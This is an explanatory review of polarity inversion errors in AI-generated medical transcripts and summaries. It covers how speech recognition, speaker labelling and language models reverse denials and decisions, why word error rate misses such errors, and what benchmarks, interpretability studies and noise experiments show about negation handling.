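# Polarity inversion errors in AI summaries and transcripts, and why fluent text hides them

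## What a polarity inversion is and where it enters

A polarity inversion is an error that leaves a summary or transcript with the opposite meaning of its source. In linguistics, polarity is whether a statement affirms or denies something, so "she has a fever" and "she has no fever" differ only in polarity. An inverted record may affirm what the source denies, or the reverse, or it may switch who holds which position. Software now drafts medical notes, meeting minutes and digests of news and research, and it can make this error at several stages. The resulting text usually reads well, which is one reason people miss the error.

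In an invented doctor's visit, the doctor asks, "Any chest pain this week?" and the patient answers, "Uh-uh." The doctor asks about breathing, and the patient replies, "I don't get short of breath on the stairs at home now." The doctor then proposes, "Let's start the statin today" (a statin lowers cholesterol), and the patient answers, "I'd rather wait for the next blood test." The patient has given two denials and one refusal. Any of the three can turn into its opposite before it reaches the medical record, and the refusal can do so in two ways.

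### From speech to signed record

*For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), a review of automatic note-taking in dentistry and wider healthcare, divides the process into five steps. A microphone records the visit. Speech recognition turns the recording into a transcript with speaker labels. A large language model (LLM) drafts a note from the transcript, the clinician reviews and approves the draft, and the approved text goes into the health record. Meeting assistants work in much the same way, though often nobody has to approve the result.

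A recording can lose the sounds that distinguish a yes from a no. *Challenges of developing a digital scribe to reduce clinical documentation burden* (2019) notes that doctor and patient seldom face the recorder, and room noise further obscures their speech. If rustling paper covers part of a patient's "uh-uh", the remaining sound could pass for "uh-huh", and the transcript would record a yes. Older recognizers handled such sounds badly even when their overall accuracy was tolerable. *The impact of using AI-powered voice-to-text technology for clinical documentation*, a systematic review, describes a test of Google and Amazon systems on 36 re-enacted primary-care visits. The two systems got about 12% of all words wrong, but they misrecognized 94.7% and 98.7% of the clinically relevant "mm-hm" and "uh-uh" sounds. Recognizers still have trouble with short answers. In *InterView-C*, Schrottenbacher,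 Hammerla and colleagues (2026) ran nine open-weight recognizers on German survey interviews, and every one missed at least 13% of the one-word lines, which were mostly *ja*, *nein* or a point on a rating scale. The next stage then has to infer the missing answer and could reverse it.

Automatic speech recognition (ASR) software turns the recording into text. Here it drops one word from the patient's second answer, which becomes "I get short of breath on the stairs at home now", a grammatical sentence that reports a new symptom. Real transcripts also contain the reverse error, in which a negation is added. In *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors produced by an automatic speech recognition system*, Harrington, Wormald and Buckley (2026) found that CrisperWhisper, a variant of OpenAI's Whisper recognizer, had turned "I did look at that" into "I didn't look at that".

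Diarization means working out which speaker is talking at each moment. If the software swaps the labels on the last two lines of the visit, the transcript has every word right but attributes each person's view to the other, so the patient asks to start the statin and the doctor prefers to wait.

Even with a perfect transcript, the language model still has to compress the doctor's proposal and the patient's refusal into one line under "Plan", and it may write "Start statin today". That line omits the refusal, so a treatment the patient declined appears as one they accepted.

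The last stage is human review. A doctor who remembers the visit may well catch the statin error. The lost "don't" is harder to catch. Harrington and colleagues point out that where software writes both a transcript and a summary, the human check may cover only the summary. A reviewer who does go back to the transcript will find that it agrees with the note, because the error was already in the transcript, so only the recording or a memory of the visit can show what was said.

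In older dictation services, a transcriptionist edited the speech recognizer's text before the physician signed it. *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* examined 217 dictated notes in 2018 and found an error rate of 7.4% in the recognizer's text, 0.4% after the transcriptionist's edits, and 0.3% after the physician had signed. Nearly all the corrections were therefore made before the physician signed. In newer systems, a language model has roughly the transcriptionist's role.

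### Five kinds of inversion

The examples in this table are invented.

| Kind | What goes wrong | Source | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation flip | A negating word disappears, appears or moves | "I don't take blood thinners." | Takes blood thinners. |
| Swapped roles | Who did what to whom | "The nurse reported the surgeon." | The surgeon reported the nurse. |
| Speaker misattribution | Who holds the view | Ana opposes the merger and Ben backs it. | Ben opposes the merger and Ana backs it. |
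| Reversed stance or decision | An objection becomes support, or a refusal becomes consent | "The board turned the budget down." | The board approved the budget. |
| Reversed direction of effect | What a study found | "The drug lowered the risk of stroke." | The drug raised the risk of stroke. |

Only the first kind involves a word like "not", so a search for lost negations would miss the other four. Speaker misattribution is an inversion only when it reverses somebody's position. *DIAL-SUMMER* (Ramnath, Chitsazan and colleagues, 2026), a scheme for classifying errors in dialogue summaries, gives the example of a summary in which an AI assistant finds a recipe yummy, when it was the human user who had said so. This error isn't an inversion, because the assistant had never taken the opposite view. In *Accuracy of large language model transcription of simulated physician-patient verbal interactions*,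 Nolan and Burke (2026) tested Google's NotebookLM, then running on Gemini 2.5 Flash. They found about 15 speaker-turn errors per visit and judged that about 5 changed the meaning, though not necessarily by reversing it.

The closest real example of a reversed effect concerns a single patient rather than a research finding. *Comparing performance of seven fine-tuned open-source large language models* tested summaries of reports on clot removal after a stroke, and one summary described a successful intervention as unsuccessful.

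Most schemes for classifying summary errors have no separate category for polarity inversion. Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov (2021), in *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK*, sort errors by the part of the sentence that is wrong. Saying that regulators "rejected" a vaccine they had approved is a relation error. Swapped roles count as entity errors, as do wrong names. *Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization* (2022), which surveys earlier schemes, does list negation error as a separate type and cites four studies that used it. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, also have a negation category. They sort unsupported statements in clinical notes into fabrication, negation, causality and contextual errors (in which the model mixed unrelated topics). In the scheme of Ramnath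 and colleagues, most reversals would count as "changed meaning", a category that also includes a mushroom recipe turned into a tofu recipe. As a result, few published error rates are rates of polarity inversion, since some count only one kind and others include mistakes that reverse nothing.

### Inversions and their neighbours

A summary is faithful if the source supports everything in it, whether or not the source is correct. If a doctor misstates a dose, a faithful note repeats the wrong dose. Kryściński, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, express the same idea by saying that a consistent summary contains only statements that the source entails. One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. "The patient walked two miles" entails "the patient walked". It contradicts "the patient stayed in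 bed all day", if both describe the same day, and neither entails nor contradicts "the patient has a dog".

This three-way division separates most of the errors that people confuse with one another. A polarity inversion contradicts the source. A fabrication adds content with no basis in the source, such as a drug that nobody mentioned, but the source usually doesn't contradict it. An omission leaves out relevant content, so there is no sentence to check against the source. A lost qualifier turns "may ease pain in some patients" into "eases pain", which overstates the claim but keeps its polarity.

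Contradiction is a broader category than polarity inversion. *Beyond WER* (Jiang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) lists transcription errors that mislead a clinical note-taking system, and separates lost negations from wrong numbers and times. In its number and time examples, the three or four flights of stairs a patient can climb become three or four steps, and two hours of pain become two days. Both errors contradict the source and could cause harm, but neither affirms something the patient denied. In the negation example, "I don't see that larger circular rash" loses its "don't", so the transcript affirms a rash the patient denied.

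The hard case is an omission that has the same effect as an inversion. A surgeon tells a patient, "You can go back to running, but not until the stitches are out," and the note reads "Can go back to running." Every word of the note comes from the source, but a patient who still has stitches would read it as permission to do what the surgeon forbade. If the surgeon says, "Don't drive for a month," and the note doesn't mention driving, no sentence in it is false, but a patient who normally drives and relies on the note will keep driving.

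We can class an error as an inversion if any remaining sentence contradicts the source in the situation at hand. By that test, the note about running is an inversion and the note about driving is an omission, though the omission may be more dangerous. Asgari and colleagues assess danger separately from the type of error. Their clinicians label omissions and unsupported statements separately, and mark either as "major" if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or management.

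Researchers use minimal pairs, two texts that differ only in the feature under test, to find out whether a system registers polarity at all. Kryściński and colleagues generated such pairs by rule, adding or removing a "not", so that a forecast saying "snow was predicted" instead said it "wasn't predicted". Paying people to judge whether thousands of summaries are faithful is expensive, so many studies use an LLM judge, a large language model prompted to grade another system's output.

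### What the "not" covers

A negation has two parts. The cue is the word that negates, such as "not", "no" or "never", and the scope is the stretch of the sentence it applies to. Schrottenbacher and colleagues had annotators mark both in their German interviews. Agreement was 0.87 for cues and 0.81 for scopes, where 1 is perfect agreement, and the annotators disagreed mainly about how far a scope extends.

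In "not all patients improved", the scope of "not" is "all patients improved". The sentence denies that every patient got better, and it is true if 99 out of 100 did. There are two ways to spoil it:

- Drop the cue, and the result is "all patients improved", a flat contradiction.
- Move the cue inside, and the result is "no patients improved". In logical notation, ¬∀x I(x) has become ∀x ¬I(x), where I(x) means that patient x improved.

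The second mistake reverses what the speaker meant about the 99 people who improved. The two sentences don't strictly contradict each other, because "not all improved" leaves open the possibility that none did, but hardly anybody would choose those words for a trial in which no one got better. The mistake belongs with the negation flips, and a checker that looks only for strict contradiction could miss it.

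Lists cause similar trouble. In "no fever, cough or chest pain", the "no" applies to all three symptoms. A summary that splits the list and keeps the "no" only with the first item wrongly reports that the patient has a cough and chest pain.

### What word error rate counts

Word error rate (WER) is the standard measure of speech recognition. It compares the transcript with a correct reference transcript:

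WER = (S + D + I) / N

S is the number of substituted words, D the number deleted, I the number inserted, and N the number of words in the reference. The patient's sentence about the stairs has twelve words. Losing "don't" is one deletion, so the WER for that sentence is 1/12, or 8.3%. In a visit of 1,500 words with no other mistakes, the same deletion gives a WER of 1/1,500, which is under 0.07%. Many visits are longer. The twelve simulated visits that Nolan and Burke studied averaged 2,226 words in about 14 minutes, and at that length the WER would be below 0.05%.

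WER gives every word the same weight. Harrington and colleagues illustrate this with "I was at home". Changing it to "He was at home", "I was home" or "I was not at home" gives a WER of 25% in each case. Over a whole visit, a transcript with a worse error can get a better score. Dropping thirty "um"s from 1,500 words gives a WER of 2%, if the reference includes them, while dropping only the "don't" gives about 0.07%. When Schrottenbacher and colleagues counted negations separately, the WhisperX system had a WER of 8.0% and recovered 93.2% of the negation cues, missing roughly one in fifteen.

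Speaker labels complicate the measure further. *Word Error Rate Definitions and Algorithms for Long-Form Multi-talker Speech Recognition* (von Neumann, Boeddeker and colleagues, 2025) compares the variants, some of which ignore speaker errors on purpose. One that counts them, cpWER, compares the words under each speaker label with what that speaker said. But it tries every pairing of labels with speakers and keeps the best, so an otherwise correct transcript that swapped doctor and patient from beginning to end would get a perfect score.

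### Why the wrong sentence is still a good sentence

A language model writes a summary one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The model takes the instructions and the transcript as input and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. Suppose the draft so far is "Patient", and the model gives "denies" a probability of 0.90 and "reports" 0.08. Both words are grammatical and common in medical notes, so the transcript is the only evidence of which is correct. If the recognizer garbled the patient's answer, that evidence is weak or misleading.

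Once the model has written "reports", every later token depends on it. The sentence continues fluently with "shortness of breath on exertion", and the plan may include a chest X-ray to match. The basic procedure doesn't compare the finished sentence with the source, although developers can add a step that does. *Introduction to Large Language Models (LLMs) for dementia care and research* makes the general point that a model may produce text without checking it against anything, and defines hallucination as text that is syntactically sound but factually wrong.

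Speech recognizers have a milder form of the same tendency, because they also favor probable sequences of words. Harrington and colleagues examined CrisperWhisper's substitutions in recordings of thirteen young British men with regional accents. In 26.5% of the substitutions, the wrong words made sense in context, sounded similar to the recording, and changed the meaning. About half of all substitutions made no sense in context, as when "haircut" became "airport" in an earlier study of Harrington's. A reader can notice that kind of error, but a language model summarizing the transcript may turn the nonsense into something plausible, which removes the visible sign of the error.

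## How well language models handle negation: tests of the models themselves

A language model may reverse the meaning of a correct transcript because it has a general weakness with negation, so that a "not" in the input has too little effect on the output. Such a weakness would matter in almost any document, since about a quarter of English sentences contain some form of negation, according to *Thunder-NUBench* (So, Lee and colleagues, 2025). Researchers have mostly tested for it with short questions, because short answers are easy to score.

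### The same question with and without "not"

Suppose a model reads an article about the 1967 Monterey Pop festival, where Jimi Hendrix burned his guitar on stage, and someone asks it which performer did *not* do this. It answers "Jimi Hendrix". The model may have overlooked the "not", or it may never have worked out from the article who burned the guitar. To separate the two explanations, Kim, Koo and Lim (2025), in *Semantic Inversion, Identical Replies*, put every question in a positive and a negated form. A model that names Hendrix both times, as Mistral-7B did, has found the fact and failed to reverse it. They call this negation blindness, and score it as follows:

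BLD = |V_pos ∩ V_neg| / |Q|

Q is the set of all questions. V_pos contains those whose positive form the model answered correctly, and V_neg those where it gave that same answer to the negated form. The questions came from TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions with web documents that contain the answers. Kim and colleagues used four formats, and GPT-4o mini judged whether answers matched. These were the BLD scores, where lower is better:

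| Model | Yes/no | Multiple choice | Fill in the blank | Free answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 30.9% | 36.0% | 49.2% | 43.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38.5% | 67.7% | 49.2% | 34.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 31.7% | 67.1% | 42.7% | 27.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 49.7% | 34.0% | 53.4% | 26.1% |

The format matters as much as the model. Claude 3.5 Haiku had the best score on free answers and the worst on yes/no questions.

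The score's denominator includes questions that the model got wrong even in the positive form, so a model that gets fewer positive questions right has fewer chances to be counted as blind. On yes/no questions, Kim and colleagues rank GPT-3.5 Turbo as the least blind, just ahead of Mistral. But GPT-3.5 Turbo answered only 75.8% of the positive questions correctly, against 91.0% for Mistral. If we count only the questions each model got right in the positive form, the blindness rates are 40.7% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 34.9% for Mistral, so Mistral is the less blind of the two.

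The models may have treated the "not" in the negated questions as a typing mistake, as a person might, because a question like "Who did not set fire to his guitar?" has billions of correct answers. Against this, Kim and colleagues cite the effect of reasoning at length before answering. After they trained Qwen2.5-7B on 1,000 examples of extended reasoning, its BLD score on free answers fell from 46.9% to 17.4%. In one case, the model's reasoning began on the wrong track, then correctly identified the question as being about a player who had *not* been sent off. So a model can take these questions literally when it works through them, though the original Qwen may still have treated the "not" as a mistake.

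Size also helped. On multiple choice, the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 scored 37 points lower than the 8-billion version. Simply prompting a model to think step by step was less dependable. It cut GPT-3.5 Turbo's score on multiple choice from 36.0% to 23.3%, but raised its score on yes/no questions from 30.9% to 35.4%.

The models were more likely to miss the negation when the answer was famous. Kim and colleagues measured fame by Wikipedia page views, and Llama 3.1's scores differed by 31 points between the most-viewed and least-viewed quarters of answers. They suggest that well-known facts appear so often in positive form in the training data that the association overrides the "not".

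*Investigating and Addressing Hallucinations of LLMs in Tasks Involving Negation* (Varshney, Raj and colleagues, 2025) reports similar results for models of that period. It tested LLaMA-2-chat, Vicuna and Orca-2 on four tasks, including multiple-choice questions and completions of false premises, and all three models hallucinated considerably on every task. But these models date from 2023, and developers have since replaced them several times.

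### Newer models

More recent models still fail the paired test. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, October 2026) reported results for eight models on questions from six existing benchmarks, covering facts, logical reasoning and images. The researchers negated each question in four ways, with "not", "n't", "never" and "by no means", and counted how often a model that had answered the original question correctly gave the same answer to the negated one. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna repeated its answer in 52.0% of cases and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 in 39.7%. The lowest rate was 37.4%, for Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, and the highest was 71.1%, for Llama 3.1 8B. OpenAI and Anthropic have both since released stronger models.

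In the six open models, the more confident a model was in its original answer, the more often it repeated that answer. This fits the finding about famous answers. One would expect the opposite from a person, because knowing that Madrid is the capital of Spain makes it easier to name a city that isn't.

Results on formal logic are very different. *Not What You Meant*, published in September 2026, uses scenarios in which the right conclusion depends on the convention for interpreting negation. In an invented example, Ana attends if Ben doesn't, and Ben attends if Ana doesn't. Either could be the one who comes, so whether "Ana attends" counts as true, false or undetermined depends on the convention. The paper compares prompts that state the convention with prompts that leave it open. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol answered every instance correctly and applied the convention properly in their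 reasoning traces. The perfect score must refer to the prompts that state the convention, because the right answer depends on it.

Claude Sonnet 5 appears in both studies, with a failure rate of about 40% on the paired questions and a perfect score on the logic problems. The most likely explanation is that the logic problems focus on negation and give the model room to reason, while the paired questions add a small word to a question with a familiar answer. If so, current models can process negation but don't always do it when nothing prompts them to. A summarizer mostly works without such a prompt, because nobody tells it which of the hundreds of sentences in a transcript depend on a "not".

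### Denying the wrong part of a sentence

A model may notice a negation and still misjudge how much of the sentence it covers. So and colleagues designed their benchmark to catch this. The model sees a sentence and has to choose its negation from four options. One item describes chromosome 2 as the second-largest in humans, with a length of over 242 million base pairs and almost 8% of the DNA in a cell. The options are:

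- the correct negation, that chromosome 2 isn't the second-largest;
- a "local" negation, that it is the second-largest but doesn't have that length or share of DNA;
- a contradiction without a "not", that it is the smallest;
- a paraphrase of the original.

Given a short definition of the task, GPT-4.1 answered 88.1% of the 1,261 items correctly and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 87.6%. Detailed step-by-step instructions raised their scores to 93.6% and 91.5%. Llama 3.1 8B scored 53.8% with the short definition, where guessing would give 25%. Eleven people with native or advanced English answered a sample of 50 items using the detailed instructions. They averaged 78%, with individual scores from 58% to 96%. Both commercial models scored above the human average.

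When Llama 3.1 8B erred, it picked the local negation 71% of the time and the paraphrase 11% of the time, so it mistook an affirmation for a denial on only about 5% of all items. Most of its errors concerned scope, and some of those would go unnoticed in ordinary use. For example, the strict negation of "He submitted the report and attended the meeting" is that he failed to do at least one of the two. The benchmark counts "He submitted the report and did not attend the meeting" as wrong, although it contradicts the original.

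In a summary, a scope error can still invert the source. If an article denies that chromosome 2 is the second-largest and the summary denies only its length, the summary affirms the claim the article rejected. Models made similar mistakes in writing when So and colleagues tried to generate the correct negations automatically. The models often negated a subordinate part of the sentence instead, so the researchers wrote these options by hand.

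Models' accuracy also depends on how a negation is worded. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports dramatic differences in accuracy between negation with a prefix and negation with the word "not", even when the content is identical. A good result on one form may therefore not carry over to the other, and medical writing often uses both, as in "afebrile" and "no fever". The same paper cites an audit by Elkins and Chun of how models handle negation in ethical decisions, in which open-source models endorsed prohibited actions 77% of the time under simple negation and 100% under compound negation.

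### What happens to a "not" inside the model

Two studies of model internals suggest that when a model ignores a negation, it has registered the word but given it too little weight, rather than failed to register it.

*Polarity inversion operators in PLM* (Kletz, Amsili and Candito, 2025) examined BERT-large, an older Google model that fills in missing words. BERT represents each word as a vector, a list of 1,024 numbers that reflects the sentence around it. The vector for "buy" therefore differs between "Sam will buy a new car" and "Sam will not buy a new car". A simple classifier given only the verb's vector was about 96% accurate at detecting whether the sentence was negated.

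Kletz and colleagues then tested whether BERT treats negation as a logical operation. They used about 15,000 such sentence pairs to train and test a small network, the Negator, that converts a verb's affirmative vector into its negated one. It also worked on verbs that were not in its training data. In 81.5% of cases, BERT's top prediction from the converted vector matched its top prediction from the real negated sentence. In logic, negating twice restores the original statement (¬¬p = p), but the Negator could only move vectors toward the negative end of a scale. When they applied it to a vector that was already negative, the classifier judged the result to be negative 99.9% of the time.

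Kletz and colleagues conclude that BERT encodes negation only partially as an operator. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because they trained the Negator only on affirmative vectors, and its failure on negative ones may be partly due to the Negator itself. Their examples of BERT's own behavior are stronger evidence. BERT completed "A beagle is not a type of ..." with "dog", at a probability of 0.83. One pass through the Negator lowered this to 0.72, and five passes changed the answer to "person".

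Yoon and colleagues traced the same kind of failure in modern models that generate text, chiefly Gemma 3 12B. They swapped pieces of the model's internal activity between a question and its negated twin and watched how the answer changed. For "What is not the capital of Spain?", the process runs roughly like this:

1. In early layers, the "not" alters the model's representation of the words that name the kind of answer wanted, "the capital of".
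2. In the middle layers, this change reaches the last word of the prompt, where the model forms its answer. The shift there has almost the same direction whatever the question is about. When the researchers subtracted that direction, the original answer came back in up to 48.6% of cases.
3. In later layers, the components that retrieve "Madrid" weaken. Others strengthen the general idea of a city, and a third group raises the probability of a favorite alternative, such as "Paris".

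People seem to answer such a question by recalling Madrid and then ruling it out. Gemma lowers the probability of Madrid and raises that of Paris, but the increase doesn't depend on the decrease. This method fails when the reduction is too small to overcome the support for the original answer, or when the favored alternative is the answer the model should avoid, as "Paris" would be in a question about France.

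The mechanism might lead a summarizer to reverse a patient's answer. A patient's "no" makes the model less likely to write "reports" and more likely to write "denies", but the shift may be too small if everything else in the visit points towards the symptom. This is an extrapolation, since Yoon and colleagues studied one-line answers.

### Is the failure inevitable?

Asher and Bhar (2024), in *Strong hallucinations from negation and how to fix them*, argue that it is, for any model that works by assigning probabilities to strings of words. Let φ be "The patient has a fever" and ¬φ "The patient does not have a fever". Exactly one of them is true, so a rational person's degrees of belief must satisfy

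P(φ) + P(¬φ) = 1.

A language model divides its probability among all possible strings, including "The patient has a cough". If any of those other strings has a probability above zero, then for the model's distribution μ

μ(φ) + μ(¬φ) < 1.

No coherent set of beliefs looks like this, whatever the facts are. The argument also applies to logical truths. Each should have a probability of 1, but they are different strings that share the same total probability, so they can't all have it. Asher and Bhar call the resulting errors strong hallucinations, claims that depart from any reasonable degree of belief.

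The mathematics is correct, but the conclusion depends on treating the probability of a string as a degree of belief in what it says. For every patient without a fever, a model could write "The patient does not have a fever" with probability 0.6 and "Temperature normal" with probability 0.4. Then μ(φ) + μ(¬φ) is 0.6, which breaks the rule, yet everything the model writes is true. The proof therefore shows that string probabilities aren't beliefs, but not that the model must at some point write a false sentence. One of Asher and Bhar's own experiments fits this reading. Fine-tuned versions of BERT-large and RoBERTa-large made no mistakes on simple questions about negated statements when they could answer only "yes" or "no", which left no other strings to take a share of the probability.

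A second result in the paper is that a model writing ever longer chains of reasoning will eventually make an error, because probabilities below 1 shrink as they multiply. But any long text has a tiny probability, even a flawless one, so a low probability alone doesn't imply an error. The risk depends on the chance of an error at each step. If each step independently has a 1% chance of error, a chain of 100 steps has a 63% chance of containing at least one. The theorem doesn't establish whether the chance per step is 1% or one in a million.

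Kim and colleagues cite the theorem as proof that negation blindness affects every kind of language model, but in their own experiments it was much less common in larger models and with longer reasoning. A limit that holds equally for all models can't explain differences this large.

Asher and Bhar's proposed repair is useful even if one rejects the theorem. They take the model's probabilities for the positive sentence and subtract each from 1. Suppose a model completes "The capital of France is ..." with Paris at 0.80, Toulouse at 0.15 and Marseille at 0.05. For "The capital of France is not ...", the values become 0.20, 0.85 and 0.95, so Marseille ranks first. RoBERTa-large gave the same completion to the positive and the negated sentence in 32 of 51 cases before the repair and in none after it. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, a version of the method raised the accuracy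 of Llama 2 7B from 43% to 72%. But the method requires knowing exactly which words each negation covers, and they tried it only on very short outputs.

### Learning a claim from its denial

A different failure occurs during training. According to reports of a 2026 paper, *Negation Neglect*, researchers fine-tuned models (continued their training) on documents that present a false claim and flag it as false. Qwen3.5-397B's reported rate of belief in such claims rose from 2.5% to 88.6%. If the figure is right, the model learned the claims but largely failed to learn that they were false.

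This is a failure of learning, which changes the model's internal weights. A summarizer normally reads its source in the prompt, which leaves its weights unchanged. The same information can have different effects in training and in the prompt, as a forum post on a smaller model illustrates. *To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?* describes fine-tuning Qwen3-32B on documents which said that Qwen3 believes some claim even though the claim is false. Afterwards the model acted as if it believed the claim, as long as the instructions identified it as Qwen3. When the information was in the prompt instead, the model accepted that Qwen3 holds the belief but didn't act on it.

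The 88.6% therefore doesn't measure how often a model misreads a denial in the text it is given. Training could still contribute to such misreadings indirectly. A model that had learned a rumor from articles debunking it would start with a strong expectation that the rumor was true, and in the experiments of Yoon and colleagues, a "not" failed most often when the model's expectation was strong. None of these studies tested the two effects together.

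### From short questions to long documents

The experiment closest to summarization involves judging summaries, which is easier to test than writing them. Seo, Moon and Lim (2025), in *The Impact of Negated Text on Hallucination with Large Language Models*, took summaries from an existing test set and had GPT-4o add a single "not" to each, which made faithful summaries false and false ones faithful. Small models then judged whether each summary contained a hallucination. On the 400 summaries, adding "not" reduced the accuracy of Llama 3 8B from 66.0% to 51.8% and that of Mistral 7B from 59.5% to 51.3%. Half of the summaries were faithful, so both models ended up close to the 50% expected from guessing. All four models tested had at most 8 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence about the large models behind commercial products.

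The paired questions probably exaggerate the risk for summaries. To answer "What is not the capital of Spain?", a model has to produce something other than the obvious answer, whereas a summarizer can copy from its source. If the transcript contains "I don't have any chest pain", the model can keep the negation along with the symptom. Failure rates of 40% or 50% on these questions therefore don't imply that a similar share of denials in a medical note are reversed.

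In other respects the tests are too easy. The denial always sits in one clear sentence, whereas in conversation it may consist of a question from one speaker and a grunt from another. A summarizer also has to merge and shorten sentences, and it can drop a "not" or attach it to the wrong item each time it rewords one. The tests differ less from real use in source length, since the documents in TriviaQA average about 2,900 words, longer than the transcripts of many doctor's visits. But each question there depends on a single fact, while a summary has to get all of its facts right. If a note contains 40 denials and the model reverses each with a probability of 1%, independently of the others, about a third of such notes will contain at least one reversal.

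The tests also don't cover most kinds of inversion. A model could score perfectly on all of them and still mix up who proposed a treatment and who refused it.

For summarization, the most useful result of these tests may be that errors are linked to expectation. Kim and colleagues found more errors on famous answers, and Yoon and colleagues found more on confident ones. If the pattern carries over to summaries, reversals should cluster where a source denies something that is usually true, and those are the denials a doctor most needs to see in the record. For example, a patient with diabetes might say she doesn't take metformin, and the summary might say she does.

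## Noise experiments on speech recognition: what one lost word does

A language model that handles negation perfectly will still write a false note if the transcript has lost the "not". To find out how often this happens, researchers add noise to a recording and trace the resulting errors into the note. *Voice Agents under Acoustic Stress* (2026), a review of such tests, points out that they need the same conversation with and without the noise, because a system might have made the same mistakes on a quiet recording. Jiang and colleagues used this design in their stress test of clinical note-taking.

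### Seven versions of each conversation

Jiang and colleagues started with 272 acted consultations from a public collection described in *A dataset of simulated patient-physician medical interviews* (Fareez, Parikh and colleagues, 2022). Resident doctors and senior medical students played both parts over Microsoft Teams, in conversations of about 12 minutes. Jiang and colleagues added either steady "ambient" noise from offices, cafeterias and traffic or other people's speech to the recordings, each at signal-to-noise ratios of 15, 10 and 5 decibels. At these ratios, the conversation has about 32, 10 and 3 times the power of the noise. With the clean original, that makes seven versions of every conversation.

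Each version went through the same two programs, with the same instructions and settings. Whisper-large-v3 transcribed it, and Qwen3-235B, an open language model from Alibaba, turned the transcript into a structured note with clinical claims, safety warnings and one of three levels of urgency. GPT-5.2 split the human transcript of each conversation into single facts, and physicians corrected the list, which served as the answer key.

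The Negation Error Rate compares Whisper's transcript with the human one. A conversation counts as a mismatch if at least one clinically relevant item, such as a fever, has a negation in one transcript but not in the other:

NegErr = 100 × (conversations with a mismatch) / (all conversations)

The Unsafe Rate applies to the finished note. GPT-5.2 graded each note against the physicians' list on a scale from 1 to 5. A note graded 1 or 2 counts as unsafe, meaning it contains at least one major error that could plausibly put the patient at greater risk.

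One of the noisy transcripts lost the "don't" from "I don't see that larger circular rash", and the note then recorded the rash as present. Qwen had instructions to support safety-critical statements with exact quotations from the transcript, but that rule can't catch this error because the transcript contains "I see that larger circular rash".

These were the results for clean audio and ambient noise. The fourth column gives the share of conversations in which the noisy version produced a false safety-critical warning that the clean version did not.

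| Recording | WER | Negation Error Rate | New false warnings | Unsafe Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 16.54% | 19.1% | – | 13.6% |
| Ambient, 15 dB | 17.25% | 20.2% | 44.1% | 27.2% |
| Ambient, 10 dB | 18.02% | 26.1% | 46.3% | 25.7% |
| Ambient, 5 dB | 20.63% | 39.7% | 66.2% | 40.4% |

The mildest ambient noise raised the word error rate (WER) by 0.71 points, or about 14 more errors in a 2,000-word conversation, and doubled the Unsafe Rate. The urgency level still matched the clean version's in 93% of conversations, so a reviewer who looked only at that line would have missed most of the damage. Background speech was far more harmful, making 66.9% of notes unsafe at 15 dB and 91.5% at 5 dB, where WER reached 54.7%.

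Even on clean audio, 52 of the 272 transcripts (19%) had a negation mismatch. The risk for each denial could be much smaller, because a doctor taking a history asks about many symptoms the patient doesn't have. If a patient denied 30 symptoms in a visit, a 0.7% risk for each would be enough to produce that rate. Some of the mismatches may also not be errors by Whisper. The definition of a mismatch doesn't specify how to identify the items and their negations, and software that identified them would make some mistakes.

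The WER on clean audio is also surprisingly high for people speaking into their own computers. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (Zolkepli, 2026) reports a WER of 3.5% for the same recognizer on LibriSpeech, a standard test set of audiobook readings. Most of the errors on the clean audio are missing or wrong words. Extra words, which include any stammers and repetitions that the recognizer wrote down but Fareez and colleagues removed from their transcripts, account for only 3.0 of the 16.5 percentage points.

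### Do lost negations explain the unsafe notes?

Jiang and colleagues suggest that errors in a few words with a large effect on meaning, such as negations, cause the unsafe notes, but their own figures at the mildest noise level are hard to reconcile with this. Between clean audio and ambient noise at 15 dB, the number of conversations with a negation mismatch rose from 52 to 55, while the number of unsafe notes rose from 37 to 74. At 10 dB, 16 more conversations had a mismatch than at 15 dB, but four fewer notes were unsafe. Background speech at 15 dB caused fewer negation mismatches than ambient noise at 5 dB (34.9% against 39.7%) but many more unsafe notes (66.9% against 40.4%).

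The increase of three is a net figure, so the effect could be larger. Noise may remove a mismatch from one conversation and create one in another, and a conversation that already had a mismatch counts only once, no matter how many more it gains. Counting how many of the newly unsafe notes came from conversations with a new mismatch would be a more direct check, but Jiang and colleagues don't report that number.

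False warnings are a better candidate, since a flipped denial can produce one, though so can a misheard symptom or drug name. At 15 dB, ambient noise led to new false warnings in 120 conversations. Here too the measures are hard to reconcile. The grading scale gives the lowest score to a safety-critical hallucination, yet only 74 notes were graded unsafe at this noise level, so at least 46 of the 120 with a new false warning got a passing grade. Either many of the warnings were trivial or GPT-5.2 overlooked them. Jiang and colleagues had physicians check the list of facts but report no such check of the grades.

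Some of the new warnings may have nothing to do with noise. Jiang and colleagues ran Qwen through an online service with its temperature set to 0, so it should always choose the most probable next token. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains why the output can vary anyway. A server processes several users' requests together, and the number of requests affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Because the hardware rounds as it adds, a different order gives a slightly different sum, which can change the model's choice between two words with nearly equal probabilities. In 1,000 runs of a single prompt at temperature 0, the same Qwen model gave 80 different answers. A second run on the clean recordings would have shown how many new warnings appear without any noise, but Jiang and colleagues don't report one.

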